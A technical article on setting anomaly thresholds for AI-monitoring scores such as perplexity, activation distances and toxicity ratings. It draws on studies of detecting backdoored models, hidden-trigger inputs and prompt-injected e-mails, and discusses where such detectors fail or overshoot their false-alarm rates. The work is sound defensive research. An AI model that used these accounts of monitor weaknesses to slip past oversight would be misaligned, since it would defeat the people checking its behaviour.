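# Setting anomaly thresholds on model-output statistics when the scores are not Gaussian

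## What an anomaly threshold is and what it promises

An anomaly threshold is a cut-off on a number. Engineers who run an AI model compute the number for every output, or for every input, and examine any case that scores above the cut-off. Banks monitor card payments and factories monitor production lines in the same way. The method is attractive for language models because nobody has to describe the bad behaviour in advance. Engineers need only a record of ordinary behaviour and a way to measure how far a new case lies from it.

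The number is the *score*. By convention, a higher score means a more unusual item, so a score that runs the other way gets a minus sign. The engineers first record scores on inputs they believe produce normal behaviour, and these scores make up the *clean baseline*. Bad items can still slip in. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a test in which up to 5 per cent of the trusted examples carried the trigger that the detector was supposed to catch. Detection got worse, but only gradually.

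A threshold can cause a false alarm by flagging a clean item, or a miss by letting a true anomaly through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Engineers can use the clean baseline to estimate the false alarm rate but not the miss rate, because the baseline is supposed to contain no anomalies.

The only promise that comes with a threshold is therefore that a stated share of future clean items, say 1 per cent, will score above it. This share is the *nominal false-positive rate*, and how large it can be depends mostly on who has to read the flagged items. The *realised false-positive rate* is the share of new clean items that actually score above the threshold, and it can differ greatly from the nominal rate. The promise does not cover the *detection rate*, which is the share of true anomalies that the threshold catches, so a rule can flag exactly 1 per cent of clean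 items and still miss every anomaly.

### Three kinds of score

Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To get the perplexity of a text, one takes the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens that really occurred, averages their logarithms, flips the sign and exponentiates:

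perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured the perplexity of personal narratives with the small model GPT-2 and found that it fell from 22.8 to 17.7 after GPT-5.4 rewrote them. The probability GPT-2 assigned to the typical token therefore rose from about 4.4 to about 5.6 per cent.

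Security engineers care about perplexity because some automated attacks produce strings that no ordinary writer would type. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter for e-mails that Google's Gemini model retrieves, some of which may carry hidden instructions. The filter computes perplexity over the whole text, or over short windows so that a long harmless message does not dilute a short stretch of gibberish. Its designers picked a false-positive rate, found the threshold that gives this rate on a set of benign e-mails, and counted how many attacks scored above it.

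A different kind of score comes from inside the model. *Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes in its intermediate layers on the way to an answer. One can average them over clean inputs and then measure how far the activations for a new input lie from that average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √( (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m) )

where x is the list of new activations, m the clean average and S the covariance matrix, a table of how much the clean activations vary and how they vary together. Dividing by S means that a given deviation counts for more in a direction where clean activations hardly move than in one where they roam widely.

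Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried this score among many others. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when a name like "Alice" appears in the prompt, and by a faulty rule of thumb when a name like "Bob" does. The detectors saw only easy "Alice" questions, the trusted set, and then had to pick out the "Bob" cases among hard questions with new names. (Mechanistic anomaly detection is the general name for looking for anomalies in a model's internal workings instead of its text.)

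The third score is the output of a classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people would probably quit the conversation. Such a score can be hard to interpret. The service closes at the end of 2026, but a decade of research relies on it.

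A toxicity score that is calibrated (adjusted to match observed frequencies) on one population is not necessarily calibrated on another. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 in 10 people would find the comment toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) also treats the score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it, and calls a text toxic above 0.5. But when *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) compared scores with the judgements of paid raters, fewer than half of the comments at 0.5 were toxic, and the relation between scores and judgements differed between platforms. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points to a likely reason: Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. The comparison with raters is the better evidence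 of what a score means.

A threshold can work without calibrated scores, but the same text must keep getting the same score over time, and Perspective did not meet that requirement either. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts with a later version of the service, which moved around 10,000 of them from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers. A threshold set before the change would have had a different error rate afterward.

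### The running example

Perplexity cannot fall below 1 and a distance cannot fall below 0, but neither has a fixed upper limit. Scores like these tend to cluster near the minimum, with a tail to the right. All the worked numbers from here on use one invented distribution with this shape, not scores from a real model. They are calculated for an unlimited number of scores, so results from a finite sample would vary around them.

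The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the mean. A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of the scores lie, so 99 per cent of scores lie below the 99th percentile. The *median* is the 50th percentile. A *Gaussian*, or normal distribution, is a symmetric bell curve determined completely by its mean and standard deviation. About 68 per cent of its values fall within one standard deviation of the mean, 95 per cent within two and 99.7 per cent within three.

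The invented clean scores are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a Gaussian, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The online probability textbook Random Services gives exp(t²/2) as the average of such scores raised to the power t. The mean (t = 1) is therefore 1.65, and the average square (t = 2) is 7.39. Subtracting the squared mean, 2.72, from the average square gives a variance of 4.67, so the standard deviation is 2.16. The median is exp(0) = 1. The 99th percentile is exp(2.326) = 10.2, where 2.326 is the 99th percentile of the standard Gaussian.

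Now take a Gaussian with the same mean and the same standard deviation and compare.

| Percentile | Running example | Gaussian with mean 1.65 and standard deviation 2.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 90th | 3.60 | 4.42 |
| 95th | 5.18 | 5.20 |
| 99th | 10.24 | 6.68 |
| 99.9th | 21.98 | 8.33 |

The Gaussian puts its 99th percentile near 6.7, far short of 10.2, and an engineer who set the threshold there would flag 2.9 per cent of clean items instead of 1 per cent. Oddly, the two columns almost agree at the 95th percentile. Somebody who checked the Gaussian only at that point would have come away reassured. (The same Gaussian also places 22 per cent of the scores below zero, where there are none.)

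Two properties of the example cause the mismatch. One is *skewness*, which Minitab's *How skewness and kurtosis affect your distribution* defines as the extent to which data are not symmetrical. A minority of large scores raises the mean, so 69 per cent of scores lie below it. The other is a *heavy tail*, which falls more slowly than any exponential curve and makes extreme values far more common than in a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. Between the 99th and the 99.9th percentile, the score rises from 6.7 to 8.3 in the Gaussian but more than doubles in the running example.

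The *p-value* of a score is the probability that a clean item scores at least that high. In the running example, a score of 5 has a p-value of 0.054 and a score of 10 has a p-value of 0.011. If the p-values are right, flagging every item with a p-value of 0.01 or less is the same as setting the threshold at the 99th percentile.

### Rare, anomalous, harmful

When an output scores 10, people tend to confuse three claims: that such a score is rare among clean outputs, that the output is anomalous, and that it is harmful. The clean baseline can support only the first.

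How rare a score is depends on which clean items it is compared with. Longer sentences tend to have lower average log-perplexity because their later words have more context, so a perplexity that is ordinary for a five-word sentence can be rare for a forty-word one. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) therefore computes a sentence's p-value against sentences of the same length from a reference model.

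An output is anomalous when something other than the normal process produced it. This is a claim about causes, and statistics provides no fixed cutoff for it. NIST's handbook page *What are outliers in the data?* describes an outlier as a value at an abnormal distance from the others, but leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. Rare scores have many harmless causes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists code, web addresses and mathematics as naturally high in perplexity, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon. It also includes a stress test in which the harmless prompts have higher perplexity than the attacks, so a perplexity threshold would flag the harmless prompts first.

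A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the item has a 1 per cent chance of being clean. If one output in a thousand is anomalous, and the threshold catches every anomaly at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, reviewers will see about ten flagged clean items for each anomaly.

The experiments with "Alice" and "Bob" show a subtler way that an input can be rare without being anomalous. In the original data, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every quirky prompt contained "Bob", so a detector could do well by noticing that "Alice" was missing, without detecting faulty reasoning. Johnston and colleagues replaced each name with a set of sixteen. With the Mahalanobis score on one of their two models, detection then got worse or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition. One of their science question sets had a different flaw. Over 99 per cent of the correct answers were "true"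 in the easy part and over 99 per cent were "false" in the hard part, so clean hard questions differed from the baseline even without "Bob".

Their overall results were mixed. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly outscores a randomly chosen normal item, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One activation-based detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. The AUROC is calculated without setting a threshold, so even a detector with a high AUROC still needs one.

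Anomaly scores also don't measure harm. The anomalies in these experiments were wrong answers about arithmetic or capital cities, which are unwelcome but hardly dangerous. If a model routinely gives dangerous advice, that advice is typical of its baseline and scores as normal.

A toxicity score does not close the gap, even though it is meant to measure harm. Hartmann and colleagues recount that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early evaluations. Later studies found that Jigsaw's Perspective systematically missed hate speech that relies on implication. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that newer models are more likely to flag harmless comments that contain the word "you". Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge 1.25 million news comments that crowd raters had already labelled. Among the comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged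 12 per cent of those without "you" and 51 per cent of those that used it four or more times. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but passed the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Haiku was choosing among verbal grades, but cut-offs on scores did little better. When each of seven language models was limited to flagging as many comments as the crowd did, the models were still between 3.3 and 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment containing at least four second-person words as a harmless comment containing none.

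People also disagree about what is harmful. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) searched for the Perspective cut-off that best matched its participants' judgements. The best single cut-offs for all participants lay between 0.18 and 0.49 and reached an accuracy of only 0.37. With a separate cut-off for each participant, the median cut-off was 0.61 and the average accuracy rose to 0.68. Even a carefully chosen clean baseline would not settle such disagreements, so someone still has to review the flagged outputs.

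### Four families of rule

Practitioners use four families of rules, often in combination, to turn a clean baseline into a threshold. *Trimming* removes extreme values from the baseline before any further calculation, typically with a rule based on the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *Z-score rules* place the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean, or use the median and a matching measure of spread instead. *Percentile rules* sort the clean scores and use a value near the top as the threshold. *Tail models* fit a curve to the largest clean scores and extend it to levels the baseline has rarely or never reached.

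## Choosing a false-alarm rate and collecting the clean baseline

Computing a threshold with any of these rules requires a target false-positive rate and a clean baseline. The target should be based on how many flagged items people can read.

Suppose that a service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, 10 of them anomalous, and that the detector has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It catches 9 of the 10 anomalies but also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the 999,990 clean outputs. Reviewers will open roughly 1,100 flagged outputs for every anomaly they find. At one minute per output, 21 people would need eight hours to review a day's flags.

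It is better to work out the false-positive rate from the number of false alarms the team can read. A team that can read 100 a day needs a rate of 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01 per cent. In the running example, this raises the threshold from 10.2 to 41.2. Any anomaly that scores between those two values is now missed, so the detection rate will probably fall below 90 per cent.

That 90 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation. No detector that Johnston and colleagues tried worked in every setting. On arithmetic, their detectors had average AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.97. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.91 on Mistral 7B but 0.49, no better than chance, on Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule for those questions and there was something to detect. If anomalies and clean outputs have the same distribution of scores, a threshold with a 1 per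 cent false-positive rate also catches only 1 per cent of the anomalies. In the example, that is one anomaly every ten days, with the same 10,000 false alarms a day.

Running several checks at once quickly increases the number of false alarms. Suppose 32 statistics, perhaps one for each layer of a 32-layer model, each have a threshold that flags 1 per cent of clean items. If the statistics are independent, a clean item passes every check with probability 0.99³² = 0.725, so 27.5 per cent of clean items trigger at least one, or 275,000 in a million. To bring the overall rate back to 1 per cent, we would have to let each check flag only 0.031 per cent of clean items, which means a threshold of 30.5 in the running example.

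Independence is a strong assumption here, since neighbouring layers compute similar things. The overall false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if all 32 checks always fired together, to 32 per cent, if no two ever did. Dividing the target rate by the number of checks (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the overall rate at or below the target in every case, but it misses more anomalies than necessary when the checks overlap heavily. The alternative is to combine the statistics into one score and set one threshold.

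### Which error a rule controls

For some uses, the number of bad items that get through matters most, and a false-positive rate does not limit it. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial institution that uses language models for loan approvals. The paper is about *backdoors*, behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a hidden trigger in the input. SAFER accepts or rejects each input, and the user sets a ceiling on the *false acceptance rate*.

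In their introduction, Hu and colleagues describe that rate as the share of backdoored inputs that the filter wrongly accepts, but their formula divides the number of backdoored inputs accepted by the number of all inputs accepted. Their results follow the formula. When 20 per cent of the test inputs are backdoored, a filter that accepts nearly everything gets a rate of about 0.20, not 1.

The two quantities can differ widely. In one test on Yelp reviews, backdoored inputs made up 5.6 per cent of what SAFER accepted, well under the ceiling of 10 per cent. SAFER also accepted 91.6 per cent of the clean inputs, and these figures imply that it accepted about 22 per cent of the backdoored ones. An older filter, SCM, controls the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs it rejects. With the same score on the same test, SCM rejected 6.6 per cent of the clean inputs but accepted about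 97 per cent of the backdoored ones.

Because a clean baseline contains no bad inputs, SAFER also needs a second set of data, a batch of unlabelled test inputs in which clean and backdoored ones are mixed. It first estimates how common each score is among the clean inputs and in the mixed batch. Next it estimates what fraction of the batch is clean. Clean p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the clean inputs should have a p-value above 0.9. Counting the inputs above 0.9 and multiplying by ten therefore gives the number of clean inputs, provided that no backdoored input has such an ordinary score. The probability that an input with score w is clean is then

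P(clean | w) = (clean fraction of the batch) × (density of w among clean inputs) / (density of w in the batch)

SAFER ranks inputs from most to least likely to be clean, then accepts as many from the top as it can while keeping the estimated share of backdoored inputs among them under the ceiling.

Hu and colleagues prove that this works in the limit of large samples. With finite samples, the realised rate exceeded the 10 per cent ceiling in 13 of 48 tests on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, though never by more than 1.7 percentage points. The share of clean inputs rejected was usually modest but reached 44.5 per cent in one test.

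These tests used batches in which at least a fifth of the inputs were backdoored. The method is of little use when anomalies are rare. If 10 outputs in a million are anomalous, a filter that accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 0.001 per cent, which is below any ordinary ceiling. The estimate of the clean fraction would also be useless, because its sampling error in a batch of a million is about 3,000 outputs.

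### Collecting the baseline

The clean scores should come from the same kind of traffic the detector will monitor. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) found that a general set of instruction-following prompts did not work as a baseline for e-mails or programming questions, so they had to calibrate on clean examples from each domain. In their worked examples for the model Gemma-2, the threshold was 5.75 for e-mails and 7.82 for programming questions.

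EleutherAI, the research group behind the "Alice" and "Bob" experiments, saw such a mismatch between the activations for the easy questions in the trusted set and those for the hard test questions. For the questions about city populations, smaller cities counted as harder. When EleutherAI plotted the activations from a middle layer, one direction separated the abnormal answers from the normal ones, and a second separated the easy questions from the hard ones that the model had answered normally. EleutherAI suspects that the second direction tracks city size. If so, the distance from the easy baseline would rise for a clean question about a small town.

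A random sample of logged traffic is a better starting baseline than a set of prompts written for the purpose, because the log already contains the unusual languages, lengths and topics that users bring. The sample will eventually stop matching live traffic, which drifts after deployment.

The team also has to decide whether one item is a single output, a prompt with all its outputs, or a batch. The false-positive rate applies only to that unit. If a threshold flags 1 per cent of clean outputs and each conversation contains 50 outputs, 39.5 per cent of clean conversations will contain at least one flag, assuming independence. Reviewers who open whole conversations should set the rate per conversation.

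Analyzing many outputs together can improve detection. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods using whole batches of test data did better than methods that took each point alone. A batch method averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B, while the best single-point method, the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.87. The batch method still gives each point its own score. It finds the direction in which the test activations vary most relative to the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to distance along that direction.

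Batch methods may not have this advantage everywhere. In the later paper by Johnston and colleagues, two other batch methods averaged 0.83 and 0.78 on Mistral, below the best single-point method at 0.85. On Llama, the best batch method led by only 0.79 to 0.76. EleutherAI also points out that "Bob" follows a single faulty rule on each task, so a batch contains many examples of the same anomaly. A batch may show no pattern if every anomaly is of a new kind, or if only ten outputs in a million are anomalous. A batch also has to fill up before anyone can analyse it, which is too late to stop the first bad output.

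Teams sometimes enlarge a baseline by sampling several outputs from each prompt. The extra outputs are worth less than they appear, because outputs from one prompt tend to have similar scores. Let m be the number of outputs per prompt and r the correlation between the flags on two outputs of the same prompt. For estimating a false-positive rate, N outputs are then worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) r)

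independent ones. With 200 prompts, 10 outputs each and r = 0.5, the 2,000 scores are worth 364. With r = 1 they are worth 200, the number of prompts. How many clean scores a threshold needs depends on the percentile, but the count should always be of independent scores. For the same reason, all outputs from one prompt belong on the same side of any later split of the data.

Finally, for each score, the team should record the source and date of the input, the versions of the model and scoring code, the prompt template, the sampling settings, and the reason for believing that the item is clean. That reason usually gets too little attention, even though a clean input doesn't guarantee a clean output. Min and colleagues tested their detector on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor. In two of them, the model produced the kind of output the attacker wanted even without the trigger. Their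 baselines therefore contained the behaviour that the detector had to catch, and the detector missed about 77 per cent of the triggered inputs. Min and colleagues left both cases out of their headline averages. Including the one on Llama-3 raises that model's average share of missed attacks from 4.2 to 9.4 per cent. Reading a few dozen baseline outputs would probably have exposed the problem.

### Self-scoring bias

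Many scores use clean data twice, first to fit the score and then to set the threshold. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, requires a mean and covariance matrix estimated from clean data. If the same examples are then used to set the threshold, their distances are too small, because each example has pulled the mean towards itself and stretched the covariance in its own direction. New clean examples tend to lie further out, so the resulting threshold flags too many of them.

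The effect can be large when there are many measurements per example. For 200 clean examples with 32 Gaussian measurements each, the average squared distance from the mean of those examples is 31.8 for the examples themselves and 38.6 for fresh clean ones. A threshold at the 90th percentile of the original examples' distances would flag more than a third of fresh clean examples, not 10 per cent. With only 2 measurements per example, the two averages differ by less than 3 per cent.

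The simple remedy is to split the clean data. Hu and colleagues fit their scores on one half and calibrate on the other. This removes the bias but leaves fewer examples for each step. *Leave-one-out* scoring uses every example for both steps. It scores each example after refitting the score on all the others. This requires one refit per example, and it removes the bias completely only if every fitted quantity is refitted each time.

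### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min and colleagues' detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, is one example of these choices in practice. It is based on the idea that activations change smoothly from layer to layer when a model processes an ordinary prompt, and change abruptly when a backdoor trigger or a hidden instruction diverts the model. Calibration uses 200 clean examples and proceeds as follows.

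1. The model reads each prompt, and at the last token the detector records how much the activations change from each layer to the next. In Llama-3-8B each change is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. For each number in the list, the detector computes the mean and standard deviation over the 200 examples. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and takes the length of the resulting list. This gives one distance per layer.
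3. The layers have different typical distances, so the detector converts each distance to a z-score, using that layer's mean and standard deviation over the 200 examples.
4. It combines the layers into one score D, the Mahalanobis distance of the z-scores from their average. For 32 layers the covariance matrix has 528 separate entries, which 200 examples determine poorly. The detector therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one to make it more stable.
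5. For each of the 200 examples, the detector refits the Ledoit–Wolf step on the other 199 and computes D for the one left out. The 90th percentile of these 200 values is the threshold.

A prompt that scores above the threshold gets a fixed safe message instead of an answer. Combining the layers into one score avoids the problem of 32 separate checks, because there is only one threshold to exceed.

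The target was a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, and the detector missed it on all four models. The table gives the average realised rates in the backdoor tests, next to those of a variant that monitors only one layer near the end of the model. (The all-layer averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B exclude the two cases with contaminated baselines.)

| Model | All layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
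| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.7% | 10.7% |

At a million clean prompts a day, a false-alarm rate of 15.7 per cent instead of 10 per cent means 57,000 more clean prompts get the safe message. In return, fewer than 1 per cent of triggered inputs got through on average on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Min and colleagues attribute the overshoot to finite-sample variance, since 200 examples give only a rough estimate of the 90th percentile. This is a reasonable explanation for a single test, because with 200 examples to set the threshold and about 200 to measure the result, the realised rate would typically miss the target by around 3 points. But sampling error should cause misses in both directions, and 53 of the 56 tests came out above 10 per cent. Many of the tests probably share clean prompts, so one unlucky sample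 could have raised all their rates together. Finite-sample variance therefore remains a possible explanation, but it would require considerable bad luck.

Self-scoring bias is another candidate. As Min and colleagues describe the procedure, leaving an example out affects only the Ledoit–Wolf covariance refit in step 5. Steps 2 and 3 still compute the means and standard deviations from all 200 examples, including the one left out. This suggests that some of the bias remains, though they did not test it.

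A rough calculation suggests that this could matter. For Gaussian data and n examples, the expected squared deviation in step 2 is (n + 1)/(n − 3) times as large for a fresh item as for one of the n examples. For n = 200 that is about 2 per cent larger, which makes the distance about 1 per cent longer. If the 4,096 numbers varied independently, the clean distances would have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 per cent, so the shift would be nearly one standard deviation in every layer. Real activations vary together, which widens the spread and makes the shift less important, by an unknown amount. The smaller overshoot with one layer is consistent with a bias that builds up across layers, but also with other explanations.

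The third possibility is distribution shift, if the clean test prompts differed from the 200 calibration prompts. This is very unlikely to be the full explanation. In the tests on e-mails and programming questions, Min and colleagues drew the calibration and test examples from the same pool of 100, using 80 to calibrate and 20 to test in rotation, and the realised rates were still between 13 and 19 per cent. However, those tests had fewer calibration examples, so both sampling error and leftover self-scoring bias would be larger.

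An experiment could separate these explanations with little extra work. It would involve leaving out each example in turn, repeating steps 2 to 4 from the beginning, and then measuring the false-positive rate on the same test prompts. Repeating the steps requires no further runs of the model. If the rate fell to about 10 per cent, self-scoring bias was the cause. If it stayed near 15 per cent, the next test would be to draw 200 new calibration prompts from the same source as the test prompts and see whether the overshoot came back.

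## Checking the shape of the clean scores and transforming them

Some threshold rules assume a Gaussian, so it helps to look at the shape of the clean scores before applying a rule. A Gaussian arises when many small, independent influences add up. Model-output scores seldom form this way, and knowing why they aren't Gaussian often suggests how to correct for it.

### Why the scores are rarely Gaussian

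Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a good classifier gives most texts a probability close to 0 or 1, so the scores cluster at the ends of the range. A Gaussian, however, extends without limit in both directions. A Gaussian with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05 would place 16 per cent of the probabilities above 1.

Distances cannot be negative, and they are skewed even when the underlying measurements are Gaussian. The squared Mahalanobis distance for d Gaussian measurements follows a *chi-square distribution*, whose skewness is √(8/d). The skewness is 2 for two measurements and 0.5 for 32, compared with 0 for a Gaussian.

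Perplexity is the exponential of an average over tokens. With many tokens, that average tends towards a Gaussian, but exponentiating stretches the upper half of the distribution and squeezes the lower half. If the averages are exactly Gaussian, the perplexities are exactly lognormal, like the running example. Their skewness grows with the standard deviation of the averages, from 0.95 at a standard deviation of 0.3 to 6.2 at a standard deviation of 1.

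Counts, such as the number of banned words in an output, take only whole values, so it may be impossible to set a threshold that flags exactly 1 per cent of clean outputs. For example, if the count follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent rare events) with a mean of 2, flagging counts of 6 or more catches 1.7 per cent of clean outputs, and flagging counts of 7 or more catches 0.5 per cent.

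The right threshold can also depend on the kind of traffic. Min and colleagues' detector, for example, needed different thresholds for e-mails and programming questions. A baseline that pools such groups can have one peak for each group.

The shape of the scores also depends on the type of detector. In *K4*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked for anomalies in the logs of large computer systems. They reduced each stretch of log to four numbers that express how typical it is, and passed these to one of four detectors. Two of the detectors are density estimators, which give a high score to combinations of numbers that are rare in normal logs. Chen and colleagues remark that such scores often look exponential or Gamma-like (the Gamma family consists of right-skewed distributions and includes the exponential). For example, if the data are Gaussian with d measurements, the negative logarithm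 of the density is a constant plus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Half the squared distance follows a Gamma distribution, which is exactly exponential when d = 2.

The other two are one-class classifiers, which draw a boundary around the normal data. Their scores tend to have a sharp edge near zero and a long tail to the right. In one comparison, they were also the better detectors, with average AUROCs of about 0.84, against 0.70 and 0.75 for the density estimators. So an engineer who picks a detector for its accuracy may well have to set a threshold on long-tailed scores.

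### Checking the shape

The first check is a histogram with a logarithmic vertical axis, because the bars in the tail are too short to see on an ordinary axis. On this logarithmic axis, a Gaussian looks like an upside-down parabola, an exponential tail falls along a straight line, and a heavy tail flattens out. A second histogram, of the logarithms of the scores, shows whether the scores are roughly lognormal. Histograms are also the easiest way to spot separate peaks or a spike of identical values.

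The *quantile-quantile plot* compares the scores with a Gaussian one at a time. Sort the n scores and plot the i-th smallest at the horizontal position

Φ⁻¹( (i − 0.5) / n )

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of the standard Gaussian lies. Gaussian scores fall close to a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation.

If the right end of the plot bends upward, the largest scores are larger than they would be under a Gaussian, and a Gaussian threshold will be too low. With 1,000 scores from the running example, the last point has a horizontal position of 3.29 and a height of around 27, but the line for a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation is only at 8.8 there. The left end also lies above the line, because the scores stop at zero while the line continues down to −5.5. A curve with both ends above the line indicates right-skewed scores. If the left end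 drops below the line while the right end rises above it, both tails are heavy. A flat step indicates tied scores, and a steep jump indicates a gap between two peaks.

The last few points are unreliable. In 90 per cent of samples of 1,000 from the running example, the largest score lies between 16 and 49. In *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, a study of battery data, Pang, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) treat scattered points at the ends of such a plot as potential anomalies. That makes sense when the rest of the plot is straight, but a heavy-tailed baseline has scattered points at the right end even when every item is clean.

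Two summary numbers describe the shape more briefly:

skewness = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Kurtosis mostly reflects the tails because the fourth power gives extreme scores enormous weight. A Gaussian has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, though some software subtracts the 3. The running example has a skewness of 6.2 and a kurtosis of 114. Small samples cannot produce a kurtosis that high. The kurtosis of 100 scores cannot exceed about 98, whatever the scores are, so a modest kurtosis in a small baseline is poor evidence of a light tail.

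The *Shapiro–Wilk test* turns the comparison with a Gaussian into a yes-or-no answer. Its statistic is

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²)

where x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎ are the scores in ascending order, x̄ is their mean, and the weights a₁, …, aₙ come from the positions that n sorted Gaussian values typically take. W is close to 1 when the quantile-quantile plot is nearly straight. The test rejects normality if a Gaussian sample of the same size would rarely produce so low a W.

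Whether a normality test rejects depends heavily on sample size. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to language models' benchmark scores. It rejected normality for all 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, with results from 5,452 models, and for all 56 tasks in a set of 263 text-embedding models. In a collection of 118 models and 114 benchmarks, it rejected normality for only 60 benchmarks. All three counts are corrected for multiple testing. Over two-thirds of the scores in that collection are missing, which leaves an average of about 37 per benchmark, and eight benchmarks have scores from just three models. Smola attributes the lower count to these smaller samples. The benchmarks also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size, but the failure to reject normality for the other 54 does not show that they are Gaussian.

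Smola describes the scores of whole models as bounded and often discrete, and many scores of single outputs share those properties. These properties did not hurt his method, because his linear predictions need only means and correlations. A threshold far out in the tail is much more sensitive to the shape of the distribution.

How easily a test detects a departure from normality doesn't show how much the departure matters for a threshold. The squared distance for 32 Gaussian measurements has a skewness of 0.5. A threshold at the 99th percentile of a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would flag 1.95 per cent of clean items, nearly twice the nominal rate. Yet in a baseline of 50 scores, the sampling error of the skewness is about √(6/50) = 0.35, so a normality test would usually miss a skewness of 0.5. If there were instead a million scores with a skewness of 0.02, the threshold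 would flag about 1.04 per cent, a negligible excess. But the sampling error would be only 0.0024, so the test would decisively reject normality.

Passing the test gives even less information about the 99.9th percentile. A random sample of 200 clean scores has an 82 per cent chance of containing none above that level. If it contains none, no test could use it to distinguish between two distributions that agree below that level but differ greatly above it.

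### Log and logit transforms

If the scores are positive and skewed to the right, the usual remedy is to work with y = ln x. The engineer computes the mean and standard deviation of y, sets a threshold on that scale, and exponentiates it to get back to the original one. A rule of three standard deviations above the mean becomes

threshold = exp( mean of ln x + 3 × standard deviation of ln x )

In the running example, the threshold is exp(0 + 3 × 1) = 20.1. The logarithms are exactly Gaussian, so the rule flags the expected 0.135 per cent of clean items. The same rule applied to the raw scores would have put the threshold at 8.1. A real baseline gives only estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and with 200 scores the threshold would typically fall between 17 and 24.

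Log-transforming perplexity needs no extra computation, since the logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-likelihood from which it is calculated. Pang and colleagues took logarithms of a battery measurement before setting limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. The limits left about 99.4 per cent of normal charging cycles unflagged, close to the Gaussian figure of 99.7 per cent. They flagged the two major anomalies but missed two minor ones.

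Zero has no logarithm, so some engineers add a constant before taking logs, but the choice of constant changes the shape of the result. Pang and colleagues suggest the Yeo–Johnson transform for skewed data. For scores of zero or more, the transform is ((x + 1)^λ − 1)/λ, or ln(x + 1) when λ = 0, and software picks the λ that makes the baseline most nearly Gaussian. Because most of the baseline lies in the middle of the distribution, the chosen λ may suit the middle but not the tail.

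For a probability p, the corresponding tool is the *logit*,

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The logit transform stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Differences near 1 that were too small to see are now as large as any others. With toxicity scores, a logit transform has made an apparent heavy tail disappear, as described in the section on extrapolation.

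### Logit scaling in membership inference

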